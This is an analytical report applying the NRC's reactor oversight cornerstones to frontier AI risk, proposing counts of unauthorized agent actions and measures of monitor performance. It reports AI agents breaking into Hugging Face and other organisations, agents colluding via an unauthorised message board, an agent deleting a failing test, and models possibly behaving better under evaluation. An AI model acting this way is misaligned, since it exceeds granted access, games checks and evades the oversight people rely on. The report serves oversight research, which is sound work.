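# Reactor Safety Cornerstones Applied to Frontier AI Risks

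## How the NRC rates reactor safety, and the AI risks to be compared

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and regulates civilian nuclear power. Since April 2000 it has inspected and rated operating power reactors under the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which divides safe operation into seven areas of performance called cornerstones. Each plant's operator reports a set of numbers to the NRC every quarter. NRC inspectors examine areas the numbers don't cover, and the agency increases its involvement in set stages when a plant's results get worse.

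No regulator rates the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) in this way. Instead, many developers publish safety frameworks, company policies that describe the catastrophic risks they watch for and how they plan to contain them. Researchers often compare these policies with the practices of older high-risk industries, including nuclear power. The ROP suits such a comparison because the NRC published its staff's reasoning, including how they got from the broad aim of protecting the public to specific numbers and thresholds, and what they did where no number would work.

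### Origins of the programme

The ROP replaced a system that many people distrusted. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC began grading every plant at intervals of 12 to 24 months. In the late 1980s, its senior managers also began meeting to choose plants for a Watch List. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), being listed usually led to a shutdown of one to two years that could cost $250 million to $500 million. Many stakeholders considered the choice of plants subjective and unrepeatable. Heads of regional offices could veto a listing, and similar problems drew different treatment in different regions.

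Two designs for a replacement competed in 1998. NRC staff proposed to score inspection findings by area and add up the scores. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, proposed to measure how well a plant maintains the barriers that hold radioactive material in, how often events challenge them, and whether the safety systems work. Thresholds on each measure would separate problems that the operator handles alone from those that bring in the regulator. The commissioners disliked the staff's scoring and colour-coded ratings, though the final programme still used colours. After a four-day public workshop, staff put forward a design in January 1999 that kept inspection but adopted the industry's tiers and thresholds. The NRC tried it at eight sites for six months before extending it to the whole fleet.

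So the regulated companies supplied much of the idea behind the system now used to rate them. But the panel that evaluated the pilot also included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, and a state nuclear safety department.

### Seven cornerstones and the course of an accident

The NRC groups the cornerstones into three performance areas. The table gives each cornerstone's aim and the number of indicators the NRC publishes for it, counted from the list in the agency's *ROP Framework*.

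| Area | Cornerstone | Aim | Public indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Keep events that upset the plant rare | 3 |
| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Keep the systems that respond to such events available and reliable | 6 |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Keep the physical barriers around radioactive material sound | 2 |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Be able to carry out the emergency plan | 3 |
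| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | Protect the public from releases in routine operation | 1 |
| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Protect workers from exposure in routine operation | 1 |
| Safeguards | Security | Protect against sabotage and the theft or loss of radiological material | Withheld |

The four reactor-safety cornerstones follow the order of an accident. The first covers events that upset the plant, such as a turbine trip or the loss of outside power. The second covers the systems that respond, such as emergency generators and safety injection, which puts water into the reactor. The third covers the three barriers that still separate the radioactive material from the public if any of those systems fail: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor coolant system and the containment building. The fourth covers the emergency plan,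 which is the last measure if several barriers fail.

Harm to the public on this path therefore requires a series of failures. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it explains why the NRC can treat a serious fault in one layer as a small loss of safety for the whole plant. The argument weakens when one cause can defeat several layers at once, so NRC inspectors check separately whether operators deal with possible common causes of equipment failure.

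The NRC also identifies three cross-cutting areas, which affect every cornerstone. Human performance covers decisions, resources and work practices. Problem identification and resolution covers how well the operator finds and fixes its own faults. In a safety-conscious work environment, employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

None of the three has an indicator. The staff assumed that a weakness in any of them would eventually push some indicator over its threshold or show up in an inspection. After a review of lessons from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the agency tried to get earlier warning by flagging sites with substantive cross-cutting issues, such as a repeated theme among their findings. In 2014 the staff reviewed the data and concluded that the flags had not predicted declining performance and had taken more effort than they were worth. They simplified the scheme and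 kept it. Twenty-five years of data on a mature industry have not given the NRC a good leading measure of safety culture, so finding one for AI companies may not be quick.

### From numbers to colours to action

The NRC assigns one of four colours to each performance indicator and inspection finding. In the table, the wording for indicators and risk comes from the NRC's basis document, and the wording for findings comes from its public description.

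| Colour | Performance indicator | Inspection finding | Associated rise in core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Expected performance | Very low significance | Nominal |
| White | Outside the expected range, minimal loss of safety margin | Low to moderate significance | Up to 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Yellow | Significant loss of safety margin | Substantial significance | Up to 1 in 10,000 a year |
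| Red | Unacceptable loss of safety margin | High significance | More than 1 in 10,000 a year |

The NRC's public page describes yellow as a minimal loss of margin and red as a significant one, which is slightly milder than the wording in the basis document.

The last column shows how the thresholds were set. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly probability that a reactor's core suffers damage, and analysts calculate it from a model of how faults in the plant combine. To set an indicator's thresholds, NRC staff took a set of these models and raised the one input that corresponds to that indicator. The value at which the calculated frequency had risen by 1 in 100,000 a year became the line between white and yellow, and the value at which it had risen by 1 in 10,000 a year became the line between yellow and red.

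Inspection findings go through a similar calculation. Inspectors treat a fault as a sign of an underlying weakness, assume it would recur at the same rate if left uncorrected, and estimate the added risk. A white finding and a white indicator should therefore represent about the same added risk.

Where the models could not tie a threshold to risk, staff set it at the level that would trigger the regulatory response they thought the problem needed. Part of the ROP therefore rests on judgement about when a regulator should be concerned, so an AI measure need not fail the comparison just because its threshold also rests on judgement.

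The NRC uses the colours to place each plant in one of the five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, which determines the agency's response. A plant with nothing worse than green stays in the first column and receives only the baseline inspections that every plant gets. Plants in the next three columns also get increasingly thorough supplemental inspections, with regional offices in charge at first and senior managers at headquarters in charge later. A reactor in the fifth column has to shut down. The table has five columns for four colours because a single red result may or may not make the whole plant unacceptable, and the staff wanted a separate column for each case.

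Two features of the scheme matter for applying it to AI. First, in 1999 the commissioners told staff to stop looking for a way to calculate the combined risk of many small problems, so many green findings do not add up to a white one. Second, the NRC mostly stopped using fines to signal concern but kept them for a few offences. These include wilful misreporting, which a system that relies on self-reported numbers has to punish, and discrimination against workers who raise safety issues.

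### Six steps, and a test for AI

Staff built each cornerstone in the same way. As the NRC sets out the procedure, they had to:

1. identify the cornerstone's objective and scope;
2. identify the desired results and the important attributes;
3. identify what to measure to make sure that the objectives are met;
4. determine which of those things indicators can monitor adequately;
5. determine whether inspection or other information has to supplement the indicators;
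6. set the thresholds of performance below which the NRC takes additional action.

The programme depends on the rule in the fourth and fifth steps, which kept a subject under oversight even when it had no indicator. Where staff could find no objective indicator, or found one that covered too little, they wrote an inspection procedure. They also wrote inspections to check that the reported numbers were accurate and complete.

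Applied to AI, the six steps reduce to five questions. Does the cornerstone have a counterpart at an AI developer? What would be counted? Over what denominator? What threshold would the result be compared against? Who could check the result, other than the company that produced it? For the denominator, the NRC counts unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, since a plant that runs all year has more chances to have one than a plant that is idle for half of it. Similarly, ten unauthorized actions by an AI agent mean little unless we know whether the agent carried out a hundred tasks or a hundred million.

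A routine indicator is a number that comes from normal operation, is computed the same way each period, and answers all five questions. A risk is measurable now if developers or outside bodies already have the data for such an indicator, and measurable in part if only some of the answers exist. If no usable count exists, the risk has no routine indicator, and under the NRC's rule inspectors cover the subject instead.

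### The programme in 2026

Nuclear Engineering International reported that 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme reached the highest category for 2025. The other five (Hope Creek, South Texas Project unit 2, VC Summer and both Watts Bar units) were in the second category, each with one or two items of low significance to resolve.

Results like these have led the NRC to inspect less. In February 2026 its staff asked for approval of the largest change since the programme began. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) supports the request with 25 years of data, over which the yearly number of accident precursors (events and equipment faults that meet a fixed risk criterion) fell by about 60%. Scrams (rapid shutdowns) since 2020 had averaged roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.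 Findings worse than green were about 70% lower per year in 2015 to 2024 than in 2000 to 2014, and indicators worse than green were 86% lower. The staff acknowledged that changed security thresholds explained some of the fall in findings, and that such trends cannot be used to calculate how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

The evidence on performance so far is fairly strong. The baseline programme's hours fell only 7%, from about 2,165 per site a year in 2000 to 2,012 before the changes, so a large drop in inspection does not explain the fall in findings. Scrams and precursors are also detected largely without inspectors. After a deep cut in hours, a further fall in findings will be harder to interpret.

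According to the staff's paper, every indicator that left the green band in the past ten years involved plant transients, which are upsets to normal running. The other indicators stayed green at every plant. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the indicators, because the colours alone don't show whether the plants were run very well or the thresholds are too loose to register a difference.

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the staff's revisions with some amendments, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The team inspection of how operators find and fix problems will take place every three years, with two fewer team members and a narrower scope. The main engineering inspection also moves to a three-year cycle. The widely quoted 38% cut in baseline inspection hours would reduce the annual total at a typical two-unit site from 2,012 to about 1,250. The NRC's *Backgrounder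 on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that this cut also includes savings made in 2025 and changes to security inspections that were still proposals in March. In April the commissioners approved an overhaul of the security programme, with a plan to end NRC-led security drills by 2028, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported.

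The indicators have changed less than the NRC intended. In 2025 its staff planned to re-evaluate all of them and develop new ones that would cover each cornerstone better before reducing inspections. They dropped that plan soon after starting, after companies told them that the agency already had access to enough plant data without new indicators. The staff went straight to revising the inspections and left the existing indicators to be reviewed one at a time from January 2026. The industry has since asked the agency to eliminate the indicator for unplanned scrams with complications (NEI, 2026). This order of events is awkward because inspections were originally meant to cover what the indicators miss, and the staff reduced them without first closing those gaps.

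The NRC is also ending the separate inspection that verified operators' reported numbers and moving its main elements into other procedures. NRC staff justified this by noting that in 25 years the inspection had led to very few findings, and very few of those involved a change of colour that moved a plant within the Action Matrix. That record suggests that companies can report on themselves fairly honestly when they face ongoing checks and the threat of fines, but it is little evidence of how they would report without them.

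Revised screening rules took effect on 18 May, with numerical thresholds for when a fault is significant enough to document as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Fewer minor faults will be documented, so green findings from before and after that date are not directly comparable. On 1 July NRC (2026) proposed a wider package of rules on licensing, safety oversight and siting. In September, gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) described a proposed overhaul that would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the cumulative effects within 24 months of the final rules, and have kept the option of restoring inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

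The NRC also rates its own work by colour. Its *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists 17 measures, of which twelve were green, two yellow and three red. One of the red measures was completion of the baseline inspections, and the staff attributed that rating to the government shutdown late that year.

### The AI risks, and the indicators developers have promised

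The safety frameworks supply most of the list of AI risks to set against the cornerstones. Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, examined the frameworks of twelve developers, and in Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they report that most of the twelve monitor between two and four risk domains. These come from a common stock:

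- chemical and biological weapons, where a model helps someone to build a weapon they could not otherwise have built (developers usually add radiological and nuclear weapons);
- cyber offence, where a model carries out attacks on computer systems or helps people to do so;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour;
- automated AI research, where models speed up the development of their successors, perhaps faster than safeguards can keep up;
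- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

The boundaries between these risks vary by framework, and some frameworks treat automated research as a form of loss of control. Model theft belongs beside these five. Frameworks usually cover it under security measures, but whoever copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has the model without the developer's safeguards, so theft can lead to several of the other harms. It also clearly corresponds to the NRC's security cornerstone. The two radiation-safety cornerstones have no counterpart on this list because they concern small exposures in routine operation, whereas the frameworks deal with catastrophe.

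Risk managers already have terms for the measures that such a list calls for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The indicators are paired, so that once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or development stops until it does. The risk tolerance is the most harm that anyone is prepared to accept, ideally expressed as probability multiplied by severity. Fixing any two of the risk threshold, the control threshold and the risk tolerance determines the third.

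Campos and colleagues give a worked example, which they call fictional, using Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must hold it at the third of a series of graded security levels to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Such links are hard to establish with present methods, as they acknowledge, because doing so requires knowing how a benchmark score translates into a yearly probability of damage. NRC staff had plant models for this step. Campos and colleagues suggest surveys of experts, anchored in measurements where possible.

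They distinguish three kinds of control indicator. Containment indicators concern access to the model, especially its theft. Deployment indicators concern misuse, and one example is the number of interactions per month in which users get past a model's safeguards. They describe assurance indicators as ones that would give positive evidence that a dangerously capable model will not cause harm, but they knew of no method offering strong guarantees in early 2025. The monthly count of bypassed safeguards is closest to what the NRC collects, because it comes from operation and is repeated every period. Dividing it by, for example, total interactions would make it look like a scram rate. Most key risk indicators instead measure what a model can do under test, which is more like inspecting a plant's design than recording how the plant ran last quarter.

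Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best provisions would score 54%. The scores on the criteria relevant to the five questions are below.

| Criterion | Result for the twelve developers |
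|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for key risk indicators | 8 at 10% or below |
| Stated frequency of evaluation | 7 at 10% or below; Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Control indicators for assurance | 8 at 0% |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance | None above 50% |
| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25%, the rest lower |

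A typical threshold is a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" that doesn't specify how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI is an exception on AI self-improvement, where it set a numerical threshold of one model generation of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind tied its security requirements to a published scale of security levels, and scored 50% for numerical containment thresholds, where all but one of the other developers scored zero. Most developers have reached the third of the NRC's steps, naming things worth measuring, and few have reached the sixth.

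The ranking of particular companies should carry little weight. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a firm that promises much and delivers little does better than one with good practices and a thin document. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and colleagues, also of SaferAI, so the group is judging developers by its own idea of good practice, which it describes as aspirational. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored dates from May 2025, and the company replaced it in February 2026. None of this makes it likely that the missing thresholds exist unpublished in comparable form.

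### Objections to nuclear comparisons

Many scholars think that AI and nuclear technology differ too much for us to learn much about one from the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the comparison and lists the common objections. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. It is software, which is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. It develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the early nuclear programmes. And there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

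Most of these complaints target proposals about weapons, treaties and an international agency for AI, and some of them are weaker against a comparison with reactor oversight. Private companies run American power reactors, and the ROP exists to supervise them. Software is hard to detect from abroad, which matters for a treaty inspector but much less for a regulator with a right of access, since AI systems running on a company's own servers can leave detailed logs. Hatz found the work on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic about adapting proven methods.

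Two objections still hold. The first is that AI models change quickly. The NRC could draw on four decades of operating experience with a slowly changing fleet, and an indicator computed the same way since 2000 has measured much the same kind of reactor throughout. AI developers replace their models within months, so a steady rate of incidents might hide a large change in what each incident could lead to. The second is that people disagree about the risks. Without a shared account of how an incident grows into a catastrophe, a threshold can be based only on judgement. The NRC accepts judgement for some of its thresholds, but only alongside others that it could calculate.

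Stelling and colleagues add that an advanced model might hide its capabilities during testing or evade restrictions once deployed, a difficulty with no reactor equivalent. A pump runs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI system might behave better under evaluation. Any indicator based on test results would then understate the risk where the danger was greatest.

Hatz replies to critics that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts and widen the range of policies people consider, and people can also learn from finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This defence is strongest when the failure can be traced to a specific cause, such as a missing denominator, no model linking incidents to harm, or no outsider with access to the logs.

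## Initiating events: counting unauthorized actions by AI agents

The indicators for initiating events are the simplest in the Reactor Oversight Process. Plant operators count upsets to normal running and, for two of the three indicators, divide the count by the time the reactor ran. AI developers could count unauthorized actions by their agents in much the same way. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser, and an unauthorized action is anything it does outside the scope its operator set. Calculating the rate would be easy, but noticing every event and saying what rate is normal would be much harder.

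### Three counts of reactor upsets

The main indicator counts scrams. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, it is the number of unplanned scrams, manual or automatic, over the previous four quarters per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. The formula is:

scram rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours in the last four quarters)

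According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency chose 7,000 hours because a reactor running at 80% of its capacity accumulates about that many in a year. The result is therefore the number of scrams per typical year of operation.

Another indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20% of full power, excluding scrams, over the same 7,000 hours. A change is unplanned if operators begin it less than 72 hours after discovering the abnormal condition that prompted it. The remaining indicator covers scrams with complications, where something makes recovery harder, such as the loss of main feedwater or of power to emergency equipment. Operators report it as a plain count over four quarters.

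| Indicator | White above | Yellow above | Red above | Basis of the green/white line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | 3.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | About 95% of plants fall below it |
| Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | 6.0 | None | None | Industry mean plus one standard deviation, later lowered |
| Unplanned scrams with complications | 1.0 | None | None | About 5% of plants would exceed it |

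*Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how a fourth unplanned scram, in the second quarter of 2016, moved Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey from green to white. If the reactor had been critical for 7,500 hours over the four quarters, its rate would have been 4 × 7,000 ÷ 7,500, or about 3.7. Even a reactor that ran for all 8,760 hours of the year would score 3.2 with four scrams. A reactor with three scrams would turn white only if it had run for less than 7,000 hours. To turn red, a reactor that ran almost all year would need 32 scrams, or about one every eleven days.

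The count of power changes has no yellow or red threshold because NRC staff could not tie it directly to risk. But when staff tested the proposed indicators on 17 plants that senior managers had already rated, power changes and failures of safety systems agreed most closely with the managers' judgements of how well the plants were run. The NRC treats both as leading indicators of the more serious events. This gives some support for counting minor misbehaviour by AI agents, since even a small upset that harms nobody may be a sign of how well the organisation is run.

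### A norm drawn from a large fleet

Staff used the core damage models described earlier to set the yellow and red lines for scrams. For the green/white line, they defined acceptable performance by what the industry had already achieved. NEI, the industry's trade body, supplied histograms of the highest value each plant had recorded on each indicator, and staff picked a round number that left about 95% of the plants in the green band. They then tested that number in a sample of plant models and found it raised core damage frequency by less than 1 in 100,000 a year.

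Staff considered setting the line at the mean plus two standard deviations. They rejected this because a few very bad plants would raise the threshold and make it easier for every plant to pass. The 95% rule avoids this because its threshold depends on how many plants are bad, regardless of how bad they are.

The threshold also has to allow for chance. If a plant's true rate is one scram a year and scrams occur independently, it will have four or more in about 2% of years. A threshold of one or two would send inspectors to many plants that were merely unlucky that year. The regulator can tell how much variation to expect from chance only because it has records from a large number of plants.

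The fleet suited this method because it had about a hundred reactors, each with its own crew and equipment, that did the same job and reported under similar definitions for years. Staff could also check the result against plants they already knew to be good or bad. Even so, the NRC found that the indicators separated poor plants from superior ones fairly well but were much less useful for distinguishing average levels of performance.

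### Unauthorized actions per agent-hour

The AI counterpart of the scram rate would be the number of unauthorized actions per fixed number of agent-hours worked in a period. Unauthorized actions that a safeguard blocks roughly correspond to power changes, since both are minor upsets that might give early warning. Unauthorized actions that reach somebody else's systems, or that staff struggle to stop, roughly correspond to scrams with complications.

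An unauthorized action corresponds to the upset in a plant, though, not to the scram, which is the plant's protective response. The strict counterpart of a scram would be a monitor (software or a person watching the agent) stopping the agent's work. Developers could count such stops easily, but the number would rise with false alarms and fall whenever the monitor missed an unauthorized action. Counting the actions themselves avoids this problem, if somebody notices them.

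### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of the agents OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

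Nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding that its agents were probably responsible. If the company had closed its count on 15 July, even an honest count would have left the attack out. A scram can't be missed this way, because the control rods go in, the reactor stops producing power, and the operators respond within moments. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, calls scrams with complications "infrequent and self-revealing", and NEI cites this as a reason to drop that indicator. Unauthorized actions by AI agents may well be infrequent, but they are not self-revealing.

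A delay of nine days would matter little to an indicator that companies report every quarter, since they could correct the figure before filing it. Longer delays are a bigger problem. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, so a second-quarter count filed on time could have been too low. Some incidents may also be hard for outsiders to detect. Hugging Face was a victim and had its own reasons to look for intruders, but if an agent exceeds its permissions inside its developer's own network, or copies a file nobody misses, there may be no one outside the developer in a position to notice.

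For this reason, a published count should probably state who noticed each event first: the developer's monitors, its staff or an outsider. Going by the dates above, an outsider noticed the Hugging Face attack first. If outsiders were the first to notice most of a developer's serious events, the developer would have little reason to trust the rest of its count, however low the total.

### What counts as one event

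METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Someone reporting this incident in a quarterly return could defend several counts of unauthorized actions: one for the break-in, about 700 for the agents that took part in it, 1,200 for all the agents, since every one had used a channel they were not supposed to have, or 70,000 if each message is an action. The choice of what to count changes the rate far more than any plausible difference between two companies' agents would.

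One option is to count everything that follows from a common cause as a single event and separately publish the number of agents and actions involved. Similarly, the NRC counts a complicated scram once as a scram and again in an indicator for complications. A developer could abuse this rule by attributing fifty separate incidents to one vague cause, such as a badly worded instruction, and reporting them as one event. Someone other than the developer would have to settle such cases.

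Reactor operators have also needed someone to rule on which events count, even though their events are physical. In the NRC's *Archived FAQs* (2007), the operator PSEG argues that one of its scrams should not count. A dropped control rod had already made the reactor subcritical before operators tripped it, and the definition covers only scrams while a reactor is critical. In a dispute this year, a power reduction at the Hatch plant settled just short of the 20% limit, and operators then held power between about 78% and 82%. The industry holds that this later movement should not make the event reportable, according to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026). The question was still on the agenda for the NRC's 23 July meeting, along with the industry's proposals to drop indicators (*ROP Bi-Monthly*, 2026).

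The NRC describes scram data as "generally not subject to interpretation", which seems fair for plain scrams. Judging severity is harder. Riti notes that four of the eight queries submitted since 2022 concerned the indicator for scrams with complications. Operators and regulators settle queries at periodic public meetings, and the answers go into the counting rules, which NEI produces jointly with the NRC and publishes, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

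AI developers have no such body, and theirs would have more work because whether an action was unauthorized depends on instructions that people often write loosely. If a programmer tells an agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the test that keeps failing, one reviewer would call that an unauthorized action and another would call it poor work. Two companies with identical agents could report rates several times apart because their reviewers judged such cases differently.

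### 122 test runs

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, made 122 test runs with AI agents and recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs. Because the total number of runs is known, we can calculate a rate, which we can't do for the Hugging Face case.

This gives 15.6 unauthorized actions per 100 runs, but only 8.2% of runs contained any, because some runs contained more than one. The count therefore depends again on how an event is defined, this time within a single run. The sample is also small. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected runs is about 4.5% to 14%.

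Comparing the result with a scram rate requires converting runs into hours, which can't be done until the tester states how long the runs took. For illustration, the rate would be about 1,090 unauthorized actions per 7,000 agent-hours if every run had lasted one hour, and 109 if every run had lasted ten hours.

Neither figure would be an operating rate anyway. The testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and outputs, so the result reflects what the model tends to do more than what its customers would encounter. Internet access matters because an agent without it has far fewer ways to reach a stranger's computer, and the share of ordinary work that agents do online varies between companies. Testers also choose the tasks, and tasks that encourage agents to overstep will produce more unauthorized actions than a month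 of routine office work.

These conditions probably push the rate above what the public would see. Other factors could push it below the rate in real use, since models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and developers may run agents internally with fewer safeguards than they apply to customers. The Institute may also have found nearly every unauthorized action, because a team can read 122 transcripts one by one, whereas a company with millions of sessions has to rely on automated monitors. An operating rate lower than the Institute's could therefore reflect either better behaviour or less thorough detection.

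The Institute's approach is more useful as a standard test, with the same tasks and settings for each new model. The results would let outsiders compare one model with the next, although they would not be a routine indicator because they would not come from normal operation. Testers would need many more runs, over 500 of each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had half the rate of affected runs at the usual 5% significance level.

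### Hours or actions

Critical hours are a good denominator for scrams because reactors run steadily, so an hour at power involves roughly the same exposure to upsets across plants and from year to year.

AI agents do not work at a constant pace. If a new model works twice as fast as its predecessor but oversteps its permissions equally often per task, its rate of unauthorized actions per agent-hour doubles, even though the harm per task is unchanged. Agents also wait for other programs to finish and start other agents to share the work, so a developer has to decide whether to count waiting time and whether ten agents working in parallel for an hour count as one agent-hour or ten.

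Dividing by the number of actions removes the effect of speed, but actions vary widely in size. One command can read a single file or launch a script that changes thousands of them. An agent that splits its work into many small steps would have a lower rate than one that does the same work in a few large steps, so a developer could improve its figures without making its agents safer. A rate per task has a similar weakness, because the tasks people give to agents are getting longer.

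The nuclear formula suggests a partial answer. The NRC counts only the hours in which a reactor is critical, since a reactor that is shut down can't have the kind of event being counted. Developers could likewise count only the hours in which an agent can change something beyond its own workspace. Otherwise, a company could halve its rate by running harmless agents in a closed system. These agent-hours are probably the best main denominator, because companies can record time without judging what counts as a step. Companies should also report the number of actions, so that outsiders can tell whether a change in the rate came from a change in the agents' speed.

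Any rate per hour also makes rare disasters look small, because one break-in is divided by a very large number of agent-hours. A quarter that included the Hugging Face attack might look better than one with forty trivial oversteps. The NRC accepts this limit for reactors. Its staff expected a few risk-significant events to occur with little or no warning from the indicators, and they send inspectors to find the cause of such events.

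### Too few developers for a norm

The 95% rule works only for large groups. In a programme of 95 reactors, the worst 5% is about five plants. Stelling and colleagues found twelve developers with safety frameworks to score, and 5% of twelve is less than one company.

The method that the NRC rejected fails even more clearly, because in a group of five, no member can lie more than two standard deviations above the group's mean, however extreme its value. If four developers had a rate of 1 and the fifth had a rate of 20, the mean would be 4.8 and the standard deviation 7.6. The threshold would then be exactly 20, and the fifth developer would pass. If its rate rose to 100, the threshold would also rise to 100.

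Regulators could get more units to compare by treating each product, or each large customer, as a plant. That might supply hundreds of data points, but many would share one model and its faults, so a single bad release could push most of them over the threshold at once. Companies could instead compare their current rates with their past ones. This would help their staff spot sudden changes, but it would let a developer with a poor record keep performing poorly. Past rates also go out of date with each new model.

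There is also no agreed list of well-run and badly run AI developers for testing a proposed indicator, like the 17 plants the NRC used.

A regulator could still choose a provisional number. The NRC first set its limit for power changes at 8, using data from 1995 to 1997. It cut the limit to 6 in March 2000 after seeing newer figures, a month before the programme began at all plants, and never added a yellow or red threshold. A regulator could start an AI indicator the same way, with a single threshold that only prompts questions when crossed, and adjust it once several companies had reported for a year or two.

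### Better detection and higher counts

Suppose a developer's agents take 100 unauthorized actions in one quarter and its monitors catch 20. The company then improves both the agents and the monitors. The next quarter, the agents work the same number of hours but take 50 unauthorized actions, and the monitors catch 40. The reported rate has doubled even though the true rate has halved.

A bare count of detected events would favor developers that monitor less. A developer that barely looked would report almost nothing, while one that had invested heavily in monitoring might cross a threshold because it detected more. One of the NRC's tests for a good indicator was that it should encourage appropriate action by operators and by the agency itself, and this count would do nearly the opposite.

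Some nuclear industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, reported the results to operators (NRC, 2002), and kept the original because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams. The same worry applies to AI if the count includes every time an employee halts an agent, because an employee who wants to protect their team's good record may let a questionable session continue.

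In 1999 the commissioners also told staff to consider how to treat problems that operators find themselves, so as not to discourage them from looking hard, according to the NRC. AI developers should likewise face fewer consequences for an event their own monitors caught within minutes than for one a victim reported. But this would only weaken the incentive not to look hard. To interpret a count of 40, an outsider still has to know roughly what share of events the monitors catch. That requires measuring the monitors, which belongs under the mitigating systems cornerstone.

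Inspectors can check the monitors separately by reading a random sample of sessions. If an inspector reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no unauthorized action that the monitors missed, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 session in 1,000 contains one. That might be enough at a small company, but a company that runs ten million sessions a quarter could still have ten thousand missed events. A sample of this size can expose a bad monitor but can't rule out rare and serious events.

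### The rate nobody reports

No developer appears to regularly publish a rate of unauthorized actions from its ordinary internal use of agents. The disclosures of summer 2026 describe particular incidents, but outsiders don't know how many hours the agents ran over the same period or how many lesser events were not publicized. Developers should be able to produce much of this data from the logs of agents that run on their own systems, so the gap is due more to a lack of willingness and agreed rules than to technology.

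Initiating events are partly measurable. Unauthorized actions are a counterpart to reactor upsets, and a developer could start counting them per agent-hour next quarter. But AI has no equivalent of the reactor fleet from which to derive a threshold, and no outsider routinely checks the logs. Until companies publish a tested detection rate alongside the count, a falling count could reflect either safer agents or weaker monitoring. Under the NRC's rule, inspectors would have to cover what the count misses, starting by reading sessions that no monitor had flagged.

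## Mitigating systems: whether AI monitors work when needed

A developer's count of unauthorized actions is hard to interpret until someone has measured how well the monitors that produced it work. Reactor operators face a similar problem with emergency generators and pumps, which sit idle most of the year but must start when something goes wrong. The mitigating systems cornerstone covers this equipment with six indicators, more than any other cornerstone has. One counts failures, and the other five each apply the same formula to a different safety system.

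### Failures of safety functions

The plain count covers safety system functional failures. Operators report how many events or conditions in the last four quarters prevented, or could have prevented, a system from shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, controlling a release of radioactive material, or limiting the consequences of an accident. The indicator turns white above five in a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water from boiling, and above six in a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the core.

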